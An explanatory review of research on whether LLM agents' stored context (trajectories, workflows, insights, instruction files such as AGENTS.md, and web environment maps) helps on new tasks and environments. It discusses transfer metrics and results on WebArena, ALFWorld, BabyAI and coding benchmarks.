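# Whether LLM agents that rely on stored context generalise beyond the environments in which it was built

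## What stored context is and what it means for it to generalise

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Its environment is whatever it acts in, such as a website, a code repository, an app or a simulated house. Many agents work in the same environment day after day, and developers often give them a *store* of structured information, kept outside the model's weights, which they read in later tasks. Each item in a store is an *entry*, which can be as narrow as the address of one settings page or as broad as advice about searching a room. A store generalises to the extent that its entries still help when the task or the environment differs from the one they came from.

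### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to label a bug report on GitLab, a platform where programmers host code and track faults in it. The agent receives the goal and a text version of the current page. A retrieval step selects some entries from the store and places them in the model's input. The model then outputs an action, such as a click on the report's title, GitLab returns a new page, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, write the choice of action at step $t$ as

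$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, x_t, \mathcal{A}_t, \mathcal{C}_t)$$

where $g$ is the goal, $x_t$ the current observation, $\mathcal{A}_t$ the set of available actions and $\mathcal{C}_t$ the text that the system composes from the retrieved entries. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, with weights $\theta$. It assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent samples one. Nothing in the loop changes $\theta$.

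Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, separate the whole store from the part that retrieval brings forward at a given step. Only the retrieved part can affect the action. *Memento-Skills* (2026) makes the separation explicit:

$$P(a \mid z, M) = \sum_{e \in M} r(e \mid z, M)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z, e)$$

Here $r$ is the probability that retrieval picks entry $e$ from the store $M$ when the agent is in state $z$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ with that entry in its input. The model stays fixed, but changing $M$ can change the agent's behaviour. A store can fail in a new environment either because retrieval picks an unsuitable entry or because the model acts badly on a suitable one.

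Systems differ in when they retrieve stored entries. In most of the experiments in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026), the agent receives retrieved entries once, before its first action. In one variant, it searches the store again every four steps.

### Knowledge in a store and knowledge in the weights

Developers could instead train the model on its experience, but training costs more, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others. A stored entry takes effect on the next task, and a person can read, correct or delete it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe stored context as changing the problem itself, so that a coding agent with project notes has to recognise and apply a convention rather than rediscover it.

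*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning on an agent's own attempts with replaying earlier attempts in the model's input while the weights stay frozen. The agent, a 9-billion-parameter model, worked through streams of tasks in four environments and was scored on each task before it could learn from it. On average, it solved 28.8% of tasks with neither method, 37.0% with reinforcement learning, 49.4% with replay and 51.6% with the best combination of the two. With replay, the agent almost stopped looking up documentation for the apps it used, while with reinforcement learning it looked up documentation about as often as before. This difference fits how replay works, since replay puts facts about the environment directly into the input. The study tested only one small model, so the size of the gap in scores may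 not hold for larger ones.

Stored entries take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Hu and colleagues argue that old and new experience therefore still interfere with each other. Old entries compete with newer ones for retrieval, though new learning does not overwrite them as it can overwrite a trained model's weights.

A store also contains only what its writer put into words. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested this on robot tasks by giving one model's text notes to other models. Notes from GPT-6-Astra more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash without any training. But the notes did not pass on low-level habits. One note-writing model always closed the robot's gripper fully on a lifted object, so its notes never mentioned this, and the models that read them did not acquire the habit.

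### Kinds of store

Two early systems set the pattern for storing and reusing context. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had an agent in the game Minecraft save each working program under a short description, retrieve the five most relevant programs for a new task, and reuse the library in a newly generated world. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to web browsing, using short routines that a language model extracted from earlier attempts.

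The least processed entry is a *trajectory*, the raw record of the actions and observations in one attempt, including steps that didn't help. For an agent that boils water in a simulated kitchen, the trajectory might read: open cabinet 2, find no kettle, go to the stove, take the kettle, fill it at the sink, heat it.

A *workflow* is a reusable sequence of steps extracted from one or more trajectories, here "fill the container, then heat it". Workflows usually replace specific details with placeholders. *Agent Workflow Memory* prompts the model to replace "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product name. An *insight* leaves out the names and details of the original task altogether. One insight from Hu and colleagues' experiments is that the agent should check countertops and tables first, because portable objects are most often there.

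A *skill* is a stored procedure, as text or code, that the agent can load or call when a task seems to need it. A login skill for a website takes a username and a password, then carries out five clicks and keystrokes in a fixed order. The agent does not have to work out each step, but it also does not see the page between steps. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, not seeing the page caused problems with flight bookings, where a site may open a list of nearby airports halfway through the routine.

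Coding agents commonly use an *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which describes one repository. A typical entry gives the command that runs the repository's tests. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) found test procedures in 75.9% of the 2,303 instruction files they examined in *Agent READMEs*. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent adds the file to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout the loop. The agent doesn't select entries to suit the task, so irrelevant lines stay in the prompt as long as useful ones.

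An *environment map* is a structured record of the pages, actions, workflows and background knowledge for one environment. In *Environment Maps*, Feng, Sharma and Maamari (2026) give examples of what such a map holds for a GitLab-like site: "MR" means merge request, and to filter issues, one clicks Filter, selects Label and chooses a value.

Some of these forms tend to be more specific to one environment than others, but the form alone does not determine what will generalise. A single trajectory usually contains both local and general knowledge. In an example from Liao and colleagues, knowing where a kettle is now helps only in that kitchen, but knowing to fill it and then heat it helps in any kitchen with a tap and a stove. Their system keeps the location in a local store and offers the procedure to agents in other environments.

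### Four distances

Suppose an agent has built its store on one company's GitLab site. The test closest to those conditions is a new task on the same site. The next closest is a task on a later version of the site, after it has changed. A different environment of the same kind, such as another code-hosting service, is further away, and a different domain, such as an online shop, is the furthest.

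Three of these distances correspond to the test sets of *Mind2Web* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on real websites. Its cross-task set has 252 tasks on sites that also appear in the training data. The cross-website set has 177 tasks on sites that are not in the training data, with ten sites from each domain that the training data covers. The cross-domain set has 912 tasks from two domains that the training data leaves out.

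Testing on a later version of a site requires more control, because on the live web the content, layout and tasks all change together. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the goal, the objects involved, the functions needed and the success criteria the same across the old and new versions of a site. If an agent's stored skills then do worse on the new version, the changed site is the likely cause.

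The distances are not strictly ordered, because a thorough redesign of a site can invalidate more entries than a move to a sister site that runs the same software.

Papers use "generalise" for all four distances. Feng and colleagues mean new tasks on a site they have already mapped. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, mean new versions of a website, though they study trained agents rather than stores. Liao and colleagues use the word for environments in which the agent has never acted, and *Agent Workflow Memory* applies it to new tasks, new websites and new domains. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a store generalises unless they know the distance.

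It also matters whether the stored entries or the method of building the store is supposed to generalise. *Agent Workflow Memory* has two versions. The offline version extracts workflows from training examples and reuses them on unfamiliar sites, which tests the old entries. The online version writes new workflows as it works through the test tasks, so good results on a new website show that the method works there but don't show whether entries from elsewhere would. *ElasticMem* (2026) similarly reports "frozen" transfer in which the trained components stay fixed but the system rebuilds the memory bank from the target data.

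Moving a store to a different model is also different from moving it to a new environment. *Learning on the Job* (2026) freezes a store and lets other models read it. This tests whether those models can use the entries, but they might be able to do so only in the environment where the store was built.

### Measuring transfer

Let $\text{Acc}_B(S)$ be an agent's success rate on held-out tasks of type $B$ when it reads store $S$. Write $S_A$ for a store from experience with $A$ alone, $S_B$ for one from $B$ alone, and $S_{AB}$ for the store of an agent that worked first on $A$ and then on $B$. In this notation, Hu and colleagues define forward and backward transfer as

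$$\text{FWT}(A \to B) = \text{Acc}_B(S_{AB}) - \text{Acc}_B(S_B)$$

$$\text{BWT}(A \to B) = \text{Acc}_A(S_{AB}) - \text{Acc}_A(S_A)$$

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier experience with $A$ on later success with $B$. *Backward transfer* is the effect of later experience with $B$ on tasks of type $A$, and a negative value means that the agent has got worse at its old work. *Negative transfer* is a loss caused by reusing experience from a different task or environment. By the definition above it occurs when $\text{FWT}(A \to B) < 0$. A more demanding definition compares the foreign store with an empty one, $\varnothing$:

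$$\text{Acc}_B(S_A) - \text{Acc}_B(\varnothing) < 0$$

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, extend backward transfer to a long stream of $T$ tasks, where $M_\tau$ is the store as it stood at task $x_\tau$:

$$\text{BWT}(t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t}\left[\text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_{\tau+t}) - \text{Acc}(x_\tau; M_\tau)\right]$$

Backward transfer is the average change in success on a task after $t$ further updates to the store. It can miss the loss of an ability that the agent gained after the first attempt. Suppose an agent fails a task, succeeds on it after one update and fails again after five. Its backward transfer over five updates is zero. Dong and colleagues therefore also measure *forgetting*, the best score along the way minus the final score, which is one in this example.

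All these numbers depend on what the comparison is. Take an invented agent that has to complete 100 tasks on online shop B, having worked earlier on shop A:

| Store that the agent reads on shop B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Entries from shop A | 52 |
| Entries from shop B | 60 |
| Entries from shop A, then shop B | 57 |

The agent solves 52 tasks with entries from shop A, 12 more than the *no-store baseline* (the same agent on the same tasks with the store removed) and 8 fewer than with a store built for shop B. The old entries are therefore worth carrying over for someone who has no experience of shop B yet, unless they can easily collect entries there. The last row gives a forward transfer of 57 − 60 = −3, so adding the old entries to the new ones slightly lowers performance. The agent still solves 17 more tasks with the mixed store than with no store, but shop B's entries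 may account for the whole gain.

Both comparisons are in use. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) make the no-store comparison by running coding agents with and without the instruction file. Hu and colleagues' forward transfer measure instead compares against a store built for the target task, so a negative value does not mean that the agent would do better with no store.

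Their results show how much the two comparisons can differ. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated house, the agent first learned to put objects in places and then to clean them before putting them away. With raw trajectories from both tasks in its store, it solved 71.0% of the cleaning tasks, against 80.5% with trajectories from the cleaning task alone. Forward transfer was therefore −9.5 points, even though the agent with no store solved only 54%. In BabyAI, a grid world of rooms and doors, the agent solved 46.0% of tasks with the mixed store, 53.5% with the store built for the target task, and 49% with no store. That would count as negative transfer by either comparison, though the three-point gap between the mixed store and no store could easily be noise, with only 100 test tasks and two runs.

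## How a store for one environment is built, and what it gains there

An agent is most likely to gain from a store in the environment the store describes, but even there the evidence is mixed. On the websites of one benchmark, an agent solved twice as many tasks with environment maps as without them. In code repositories, instruction files have not measurably changed how many tasks agents solve.

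### From a recorded click to an entry

Feng and colleagues built their maps from 179 trajectories of people working on the websites of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks. Researchers run WebArena's sites on their own servers, so the pages stay the same between tests. The maps cover an online shop, a shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a GitLab site and OpenStreetMap. Each trajectory contains screenshots, page contents, network traffic and a timed list of actions. A five-phase pipeline turns these recordings into the pages, actions, workflows and background knowledge that make up a map.

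The first phase splits each trajectory into steps. A language model reads each raw event along with the surrounding page and writes a name, a description and an outcome, and the pipeline adds the page's address. For example, if a person filters the issues of GitLab project 7 and finishes by clicking the label "bug", the click becomes a step called "Click bug". Its outcome is that only issues labelled "bug" remain in the list, and its address is /projects/7/issues.

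The second phase turns steps into actions. It copies the click and marks it as "taken". A language model then searches the same page for controls the person didn't use, such as a "New issue" button, and adds them as "potential" actions. The map can therefore include actions that nobody took, but their expected outcomes are only the model's predictions.

In the third phase, a language model groups actions that have the same verb and the same kind of target and differ only in a value. For example, clicks on "bug" and "help wanted" in two different trajectories become a single action $a = (t, V)$, where $t$ is the template "Click {label}" and $V$ lists the two values that people clicked.

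The fourth phase sorts actions by page. Fixed rules replace the changeable parts of each address, so that /projects/7/issues and /projects/12/issues both become /projects/{id}/issues. Actions with the same address pattern go into one page entry, and a language model names and describes the page. A model also extracts definitions and short procedures, including the one for filtering issues by label.

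The last phase merges the results from all trajectories by fixed rules. It combines pages that have the same address pattern, along with their lists of actions, and removes duplicate pieces of knowledge. The entry for the click now holds the template, the values seen so far, and the trajectory and step that each value came from, so a person can check the entry against the evidence. The GitLab map draws on 41 trajectories with 491 steps and covers 96 pages. Its schema has fields for what must be true before an action and what changes after it, but the pipeline fills them with descriptions that it does not check on the site.

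Building a map took between 13 and 31 minutes and cost about $1 to $4 per site, using 19 trajectories for the forum and up to 45 for the shop. These figures exclude the time people spent recording the trajectories. Whether a map is worth building also depends on how many tasks the agent will do on the site. Some agents don't need human trajectories. The agent in *WebChallenger* (2026) explores a site first, and its memory is reset to its post-exploration state before each test task.

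### Results on WebArena

In March 2026, Feng and colleagues reported results for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no store, with the raw trajectories as files, and with the raw trajectories plus the maps. The agent decided when to open these files, using ordinary tools for reading and searching. It had at most 30 steps and 180 seconds for each task.

| Site | Tasks | No store | Raw trajectories | Trajectories and maps |
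|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 106 | 13.2% | 58.5% | 60.4% |
| GitLab | 180 | 8.3% | 11.7% | 22.8% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 11.5% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Online shop | 187 | 15.5% | 21.4% | 24.1% |
| OpenStreetMap | 109 | 32.1% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 812 | 14.2% | 23.3% | 28.2% |

(The online shop's percentages follow from the totals and the other rows.)

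The maps gave the largest gains over the raw trajectories on GitLab and the shop's administration site, which both have many pages with many controls on each. They gave no gain on OpenStreetMap. Feng and colleagues conclude that structure helps on sites that are hard to navigate, while on a simple site like the forum the raw trajectories already contain most of what the agent needs.

That reading of the forum result is doubtful. Agents with the raw trajectories opened a file in only 3.2% of tasks, or about 26 of the 812, yet they solved 74 more tasks than agents with no store, 48 of them on the forum. Even if every opened file had turned a failure into a success, most of the gain would remain unexplained. Agents could also have read the files through the command line, but in at least half of the tasks they made no tool calls.

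Missing data may be part of the explanation. The scoring program uses a log of each attempt's network traffic, but logs exist for only 611 of the baseline attempts, compared with 811 in each of the other two conditions. If the program counted attempts without logs as failures, the baseline success rate of 14.2% (115 of 812 attempts) is too low. Among only the attempts with logs, it would be 18.8% (115 of 611).

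The comparison between maps and raw trajectories does not have this problem. The difference is 4.9 points, or about 2.3 standard errors if the attempts are independent, so it is probably real. But it is not a fair comparison of two ways to record experience, because the agent hardly looked at the raw trajectories. Each one consisted of hundreds of files in a format meant for a browser-testing tool. The maps were indexed text, and agents with maps opened files in 92% of tasks and made about 12 tool calls per task. The benefit of the maps on these sites could plausibly be between 5 and 14 points.

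### New tasks on the same sites

Feng and colleagues claim that the maps generalise beyond the tasks that people demonstrated. On the 633 of 812 tasks that had no trajectory, success rose from 12.6% with no store to 23.1% with raw trajectories and 26.9% with maps. The maps therefore helped with tasks that nobody had recorded, but all of these tasks were on sites that the maps already described, so the result covers only the shortest of the four distances.

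Some of the tasks may not have been very new either. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, so on average more than three tasks share a template and differ in details such as a name or a date. If each of the 179 trajectories came from a different template, they would cover about three quarters of the templates, and many "undemonstrated" tasks would be variants of demonstrated ones. A stricter test would hold back whole templates. The paper's new benchmark would suit this, since each of its 300 tasks has its own template.

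The results also suggest that maps help more when a task is close to a recorded one. Maps beat raw trajectories by 9.0 points on tasks with their own recorded trajectory and by 3.8 points on the rest.

On tasks that span several sites, the agent solved 1 of 48 with no store and 0 of 48 with maps. Feng and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, because each map covers one environment and does not describe how to carry information from one site to another. The result is weak evidence against maps, though, since an agent that solves 1 task in 48 may be unable to do such tasks with any store. Feng and colleagues also warn that maps may become stale as sites change, and they leave detecting stale entries to future work.

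### WebArena at the end of 2026

The 14.2% baseline was already low when Feng and colleagues reported it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that WebArena scores had by then risen from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, with the higher score achieved by a specialised system described in 2025. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores on WebArena-Verified, the audited version of the benchmark that Feng and colleagues also used. The best model, NorthCUA-Pro, solved 73.9% of tasks, compared with 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. NorthCUA-Pro solved 17 of the 48 tasks that span several sites.

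These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the agents differ in more than their models. For example, NorthCUA's web agent sees screenshots as well as the page's text, and one of its successful attempts took 93 decisions, three times the limit in the map experiment. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) makes the same point about two systems that exceed 70% on the original WebArena. Both combine a strong model with search, adaptive memory and other components, so nobody can tell from the score how much the memory contributed.

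A store has less to fix for an agent that fails 30% of tasks than for one that fails 86%, and the stronger agent's remaining failures may have causes other than not knowing the site. A result from *ScienceCUA* (2026) suggests the same, though on different software. A library of skills and reference notes for six scientific applications raised the success rate of GPT-6 Astra, a strong model, from 75.19% to 77.30%. Whether an environment map would still help a current model on WebArena is an open question.

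### Instruction files in code repositories

The largest test of instruction files found no clear benefit. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported problems in popular Python repositories, and on 138 tasks from 12 less-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. An agent succeeded at a task if its code change passed all the tests for that task.

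Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular repositories and 2 points on the others. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is distinguishable from chance. The generated files did raise the cost of a task, by 20% on the popular repositories and 23% on the others.

The instruction files changed how the agents worked. Agents used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the repository. Most of the generated files contained an overview of the repository, but agents that had one took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as agents without one. One model took more steps because it kept looking for an instruction file that was already in its input.

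Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, instead found that an agent ran faster and produced less output with an instruction file. They had OpenAI's Codex agent repeat 124 small code changes from ten repositories, with and without the file. With it, the median running time was 28.6% lower and the median number of output tokens was 16.6% lower. They did not measure whether the resulting code was correct, so the study does not show whether instruction files help agents succeed.

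The two results on cost can both be right, because an instruction file changes what the agent does, which can add work or reduce it. Instructions about testing added work in the generated files that Gloaguen and colleagues studied. When they deleted those sections, the cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on the less-known repositories, with no significant change in success.

In one repository studied in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), the instruction file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, compared with 3.67 without it, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This comparison rests on five tasks and could be chance, but it is plausible that an agent would run the suite less often after being warned that it is slow.

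Khatri designed the study, published in July 2026, to explain why earlier work disagreed. Claude Code and Codex worked on up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories, attempting each task three times under each of three conditions: no instruction file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages that the agent could open when it wanted. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts with no file, 55.6% with the whole file and 55.6% with the topic pages. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, respectively.

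Those numbers alone are weak evidence. By Khatri's calculation, a study of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri's analysis of near misses, attempts that failed only one to four tests, is more useful. In one, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly. In another, it was supposed to refresh a login token before the token expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri found no near miss that one more fact about the repository would have fixed. When both agents repeated the two tasks that came closest to being about project conventions, the instruction file did not raise the success rate on either task.

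### Full history against memory systems

A store can also perform worse than the agent's own unedited history. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task2Quiz, a test that measures what an agent knows about an environment separately from what it can do there. The environments are 30 text-based games with rooms, doors, containers and keys. The agent first works through a set of tasks chosen to lead it past every room and object it can reach. It then answers questions about the world, such as where an object is, which rooms connect and which key fits which lock. If the agent never came across the evidence for an answer, the correct response is that the question is unanswerable.

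Liu and colleagues gave three models either the full history of their interactions or one of three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM), which store and retrieve selected information.

| Model | Tasks solved with full history | Tasks solved with memory systems | Quiz score with full history | Quiz score with memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 39.3–51.3% | 52.4% | 46.2–51.7% |
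| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 43.3–54.5% | 54.3% | 52.4–54.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 18.3–27.7% | 58.6% | 55.0–60.3% |

Every model solved more tasks with the full history than with any of the memory systems. The quiz scores were closer, and A-MEM was slightly ahead for two of the three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the memory systems' summaries leave out small details that the agent later needs.

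Every condition in this experiment included some record of the past, so the results do not show that memory systems are worse than no memory. The full history is a store of raw trajectories. It was short enough to use whole because even the hardest games had only about 12 tasks each. An agent that works on the same site for months could not fit its full history in its input.

This result looks like the reverse of the one on WebArena, where structured maps beat raw trajectories. The way the agents received the raw material probably explains much of the difference. In the games, the history was plain text in the model's context, while on WebArena it was stored in hundreds of files that the agent had to open and seldom did.

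In the quiz, models did worst overall on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which an agent learns only by trying to open it. Agents that go straight for their goal make few such attempts. A store built from their trajectories will lack these facts however the trajectories are summarised, unless someone adds a step like the search for unused controls in the environment maps.

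### What the agent can find out by looking

The contrast between websites and code repositories makes sense if a store helps mainly with facts that take many steps to look up. A coding agent can search an entire repository with one command, and the README, tests and configuration files already contain much of what goes into an instruction file. A web agent sees one page at a time and has to click through menus to find a setting in GitLab. In the map experiment, each click used up one of the agent's 30 steps.

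Gloaguen and colleagues tested this idea. After generating the instruction files, they deleted all other documentation from the repositories and ran three of the four agents again. The generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than developer-written files. The gain is small, but it appeared once the other documentation was gone, as one would expect if the files had been repeating what the agents could read elsewhere. This may also explain why some developers report that instruction files help them, since many small repositories have hardly any documentation.

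Ease of looking things up cannot be the whole explanation. The near misses that Khatri examined were failures of skill, which a store of facts would not have prevented, however hard the facts were to find. The agent's strength may also matter. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-Coder, gained most from developers' files, rising from 45.7% to 53.6%, while the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 73.2% to 70.3%. With standard errors of about 4 points, this pattern could be chance, though it agrees with GPT-6 Astra's small gain from a skill library. No experiment has varied both the agent's strength and the difficulty of looking things up, so we don't know how much each contributes.

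Gloaguen and colleagues advise writing down only instructions that the repository does not already contain, such as an unusual convention. The warning about the 20-minute test suite is a good example, because an agent without it has to run the suite to find out how long it takes. An overview copied from the repository, by contrast, uses tokens in every session and can go out of date when the code changes.

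## What carries over to other tasks and environments

General advice carries over to new tasks more safely than detailed procedures do, but it often improves results by only a few percentage points. Detailed procedures help most on the type of task they came from. An agent that applies one to a task that needs different steps can fail when it would have succeeded with a better stored entry or none at all. Most of this evidence comes from new tasks in a familiar environment, so we know much less about how well advice or procedures carry over to a different one.

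### From an easier household task to a harder one

Hu and colleagues ran a controlled test of how the form of an entry affects transfer. Their agent started with an empty store and worked through 200 tasks of one type, adding an entry after every attempt, successful or not. It then worked through 200 tasks of a harder type, using and extending the same store, before attempting 100 test tasks of that type. For comparison, another agent learned from the harder tasks alone.

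With no store, the agent solved 95% of the easier ALFWorld tasks, which were to put an object somewhere, but 54% of the harder ones, which were to clean the object first. In BabyAI, again with no store, it solved 70% of the easier tasks, which were a mixture of going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, but 49% of the harder ones, which were to find a named object.

The entries were either raw trajectories or insights that a language model had written from them, about three per attempt. In the main comparison, the agent retrieved one trajectory or one bundle of insights before starting a task. Hu and colleagues also tried storing each insight separately and having the agent search the insights again every four steps. The table gives success rates on the harder tasks.

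| Form of the entries | ALFWorld, store from cleaning tasks only | ALFWorld, store from both types | BabyAI, store from finding tasks only | BabyAI, store from both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 80.5% | 71.0% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| Bundled insights | 65.5% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| Separate insights | 55.0% | 53.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| Separate insights, searched every four steps | 79.5% | 78.0% | 48.0% | 45.5% |

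Storing experience from the easier task as trajectories lowered success by 9.5 points in ALFWorld, as described earlier, and by 7.5 points in BabyAI. Storing the same experience as bundled insights raised success by 6.5 and 9.0 points, respectively. Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract entries are safer to reuse.

These figures make the two forms look further apart than they are. In ALFWorld, agents scored 71.0% with trajectories and 72.0% with bundled insights. The trajectories show a loss and the insights a gain because each is compared with a store built from cleaning tasks alone, and cleaning trajectories worked much better than cleaning insights. Both mixed stores were far better than no store. BabyAI gives better evidence for insights. The agent there solved 55.0% of tasks with bundled insights from both types of task, against 46.0% with trajectories and 49% with no store.

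Forward transfer can be misleading on its own, as the separate insights show. They produced the largest value in the study, +15.0 points in BabyAI, yet that agent ended slightly below its rate with no store. When its store held only insights from finding tasks, they were so alike that 240 retrievals returned only 13 different ones, and its success had dropped to 32.0%. In ALFWorld, the agent that searched every four steps had slightly negative forward transfer but the best score of any agent with a mixed store. With 100 test tasks and two runs, each score has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so most of these differences could individually be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that trajectories lost and bundled insights gained in both environments.

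### The missing cleaning step

In one ALFWorld failure, a trajectory from the easier task misled an agent that had to put a clean bowl in the fridge. The agent retrieved a trajectory in which it had put a bowl away without cleaning it. It then found a bowl on the dining table, reasoned that "it's reasonable to assume it's clean", put it straight in the fridge and failed. The agent with insights and the agent that had learned only from cleaning tasks both washed the bowl first.

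By then the store also held trajectories of cleaning tasks, so retrieval was part of the problem. The system ranked entries by the words they shared with the new task, and "put some bowl on fridge" shares most of its words with "put a clean bowl in fridge". The agent looked up bundled insights in much the same way, so it probably received insights from the wrong type of task about as often. But advice to check the countertops first does no harm in a task that also involves cleaning an object.

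The problem mostly disappears in the opposite direction. An agent that has learned to clean objects and then put them away can still complete a putting task, with one unnecessary step. When the agent learned the cleaning tasks first, its success on putting tasks fell by 0.5 points with trajectories and 2.5 points with insights. In BabyAI, both forms gave gains of about 7 points. Copying a procedure with an extra step is safer than copying one with a missing step, at least where the extra step does no harm.

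Later experience also affected performance on the tasks the agent had learned first. When it moved from the harder task to the easier one in BabyAI, its success on the harder task fell by 4.0 points with trajectories and rose by 3.5 with bundled insights. In ALFWorld, it fell by 5.5 points with trajectories and 3.5 with bundled insights. The largest drop was 10 points on BabyAI's mixed tasks, after an agent with separate insights moved on to the finding tasks. Near-identical advice about searching rooms had filled the store, and the agent often retrieved it in place of the older insights.

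### Why the losses fall on hard cases

Hu and colleagues divided the test tasks into easy cases, which the agent had solved without a store, and hard cases, which it had failed without one. In ALFWorld, 54 of the cleaning tasks were easy and 46 were hard. Adding trajectories from the putting tasks raised success on the easy cases by 4.6 points and lowered it on the hard cases by 26.1 points, so the agent solved about 2.5 more easy tasks and 12 fewer hard ones. In BabyAI, success fell by 2.0 points on the easy cases and 12.7 on the hard ones.

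The likely reason is that an agent can solve an easy case no matter what it retrieves, but depends on the retrieved entry to solve a hard one. If that entry leaves out a step, the agent doesn't know enough to add it. This matters because hard cases are the ones people would want a store for.

The comparison here is again with a store built for the target task. Hard cases are by definition those that the agent fails without a store, so adding one cannot make it do worse on them. The ALFWorld agent with trajectories from both types of task solved 71 tasks. Only 54 of the available tasks were easy, so it must have solved at least 17 of the 46 hard cases. With unsuitable trajectories in its store, it got only part of the help that suitable ones would have given. An agent that does worse with a store than without one, as this one did in BabyAI, must also be failing tasks that it could have solved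 without the store.

### From one kind of programming to another

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested a larger change of task, from one kind of programming to another. Their six benchmarks cover competition problems, exercises in several programming languages, repairs to real code repositories, command-line jobs, machine-learning research and the replication of scientific papers. For each benchmark, the agent's store held only entries from the other five.

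The entries came in four forms: trajectories, workflows, insights, and summaries of what the agent had done and why it had succeeded or failed. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini and received three entries at the start of each task.

| Form of the entries | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| Trajectories | 53.4% | 43.8% |
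| Workflows | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Summaries | 54.6% | 45.1% |
| Insights | 56.0% | 45.4% |

Success rose with each step towards more abstract entries. Trajectories did not lower the success rate on average, but the agent solved fewer command-line and machine-learning tasks with them. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues sorted the insights by how easily a language model could guess the original task from them. On three benchmarks, the agent did 1.1 points better with the insights that made the task hardest to guess.

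The overall gain of 3.7 percentage points with insights is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers sampled at most 100 tasks from each benchmark, and the agent solved 18 more of the 491 tasks with insights than without. Seven of those 18 came from replicating scientific papers, where the agent went from solving 10 of 90 tasks to solving 17. The largest gain on any benchmark, 8.3 percentage points on machine-learning research, was one task out of 12.

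The 3.7-point gain is based on counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The average per attempt, which is closer to what a user who runs the agent once would see, rose by 1.9 points. Two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, gained 2.0 and 1.2 points per attempt. Since all three models improved, a small benefit is likely.

Most of what transferred was working habits. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine the tasks that the agent failed with no store but solved with insights, and sort the reasons into ten categories. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Most of the rest came from habits such as making small edits, testing them at once and checking the required output format. One task was to change how Django, a Python web framework, handles a type of database query. The agent failed with no store but succeeded after reading an insight from the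 competition problems that recommended writing a few quick tests to check a fix. This analysis looks only at successes, and the agent might have solved some of those tasks on another try without the insights.

The six benchmarks are also more alike than their subjects suggest, because the agent worked through the same program and the same kind of command line on all of them. One of the ten categories covers how to submit an answer in the format the system expects, and another covers how to write files without breaking the command line's quoting rules. This knowledge is specific to the environment the benchmarks share and would be of little use to an agent that had to click through a graphical program.

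On three of the benchmarks, Kim and colleagues also compared their insights with those of ReasoningBank, a system that learns from the target benchmark. The agent solved 63.0% of tasks with insights from other benchmarks, 60.1% with ReasoningBank's and 58.4% with no stored insights. Size may explain the difference between the two stores, because the store built from other benchmarks held 431 entries and ReasoningBank's held 97, and Kim and colleagues found that success rose with the number of entries. It would be surprising if experience from elsewhere were better than experience from the same kind of task.

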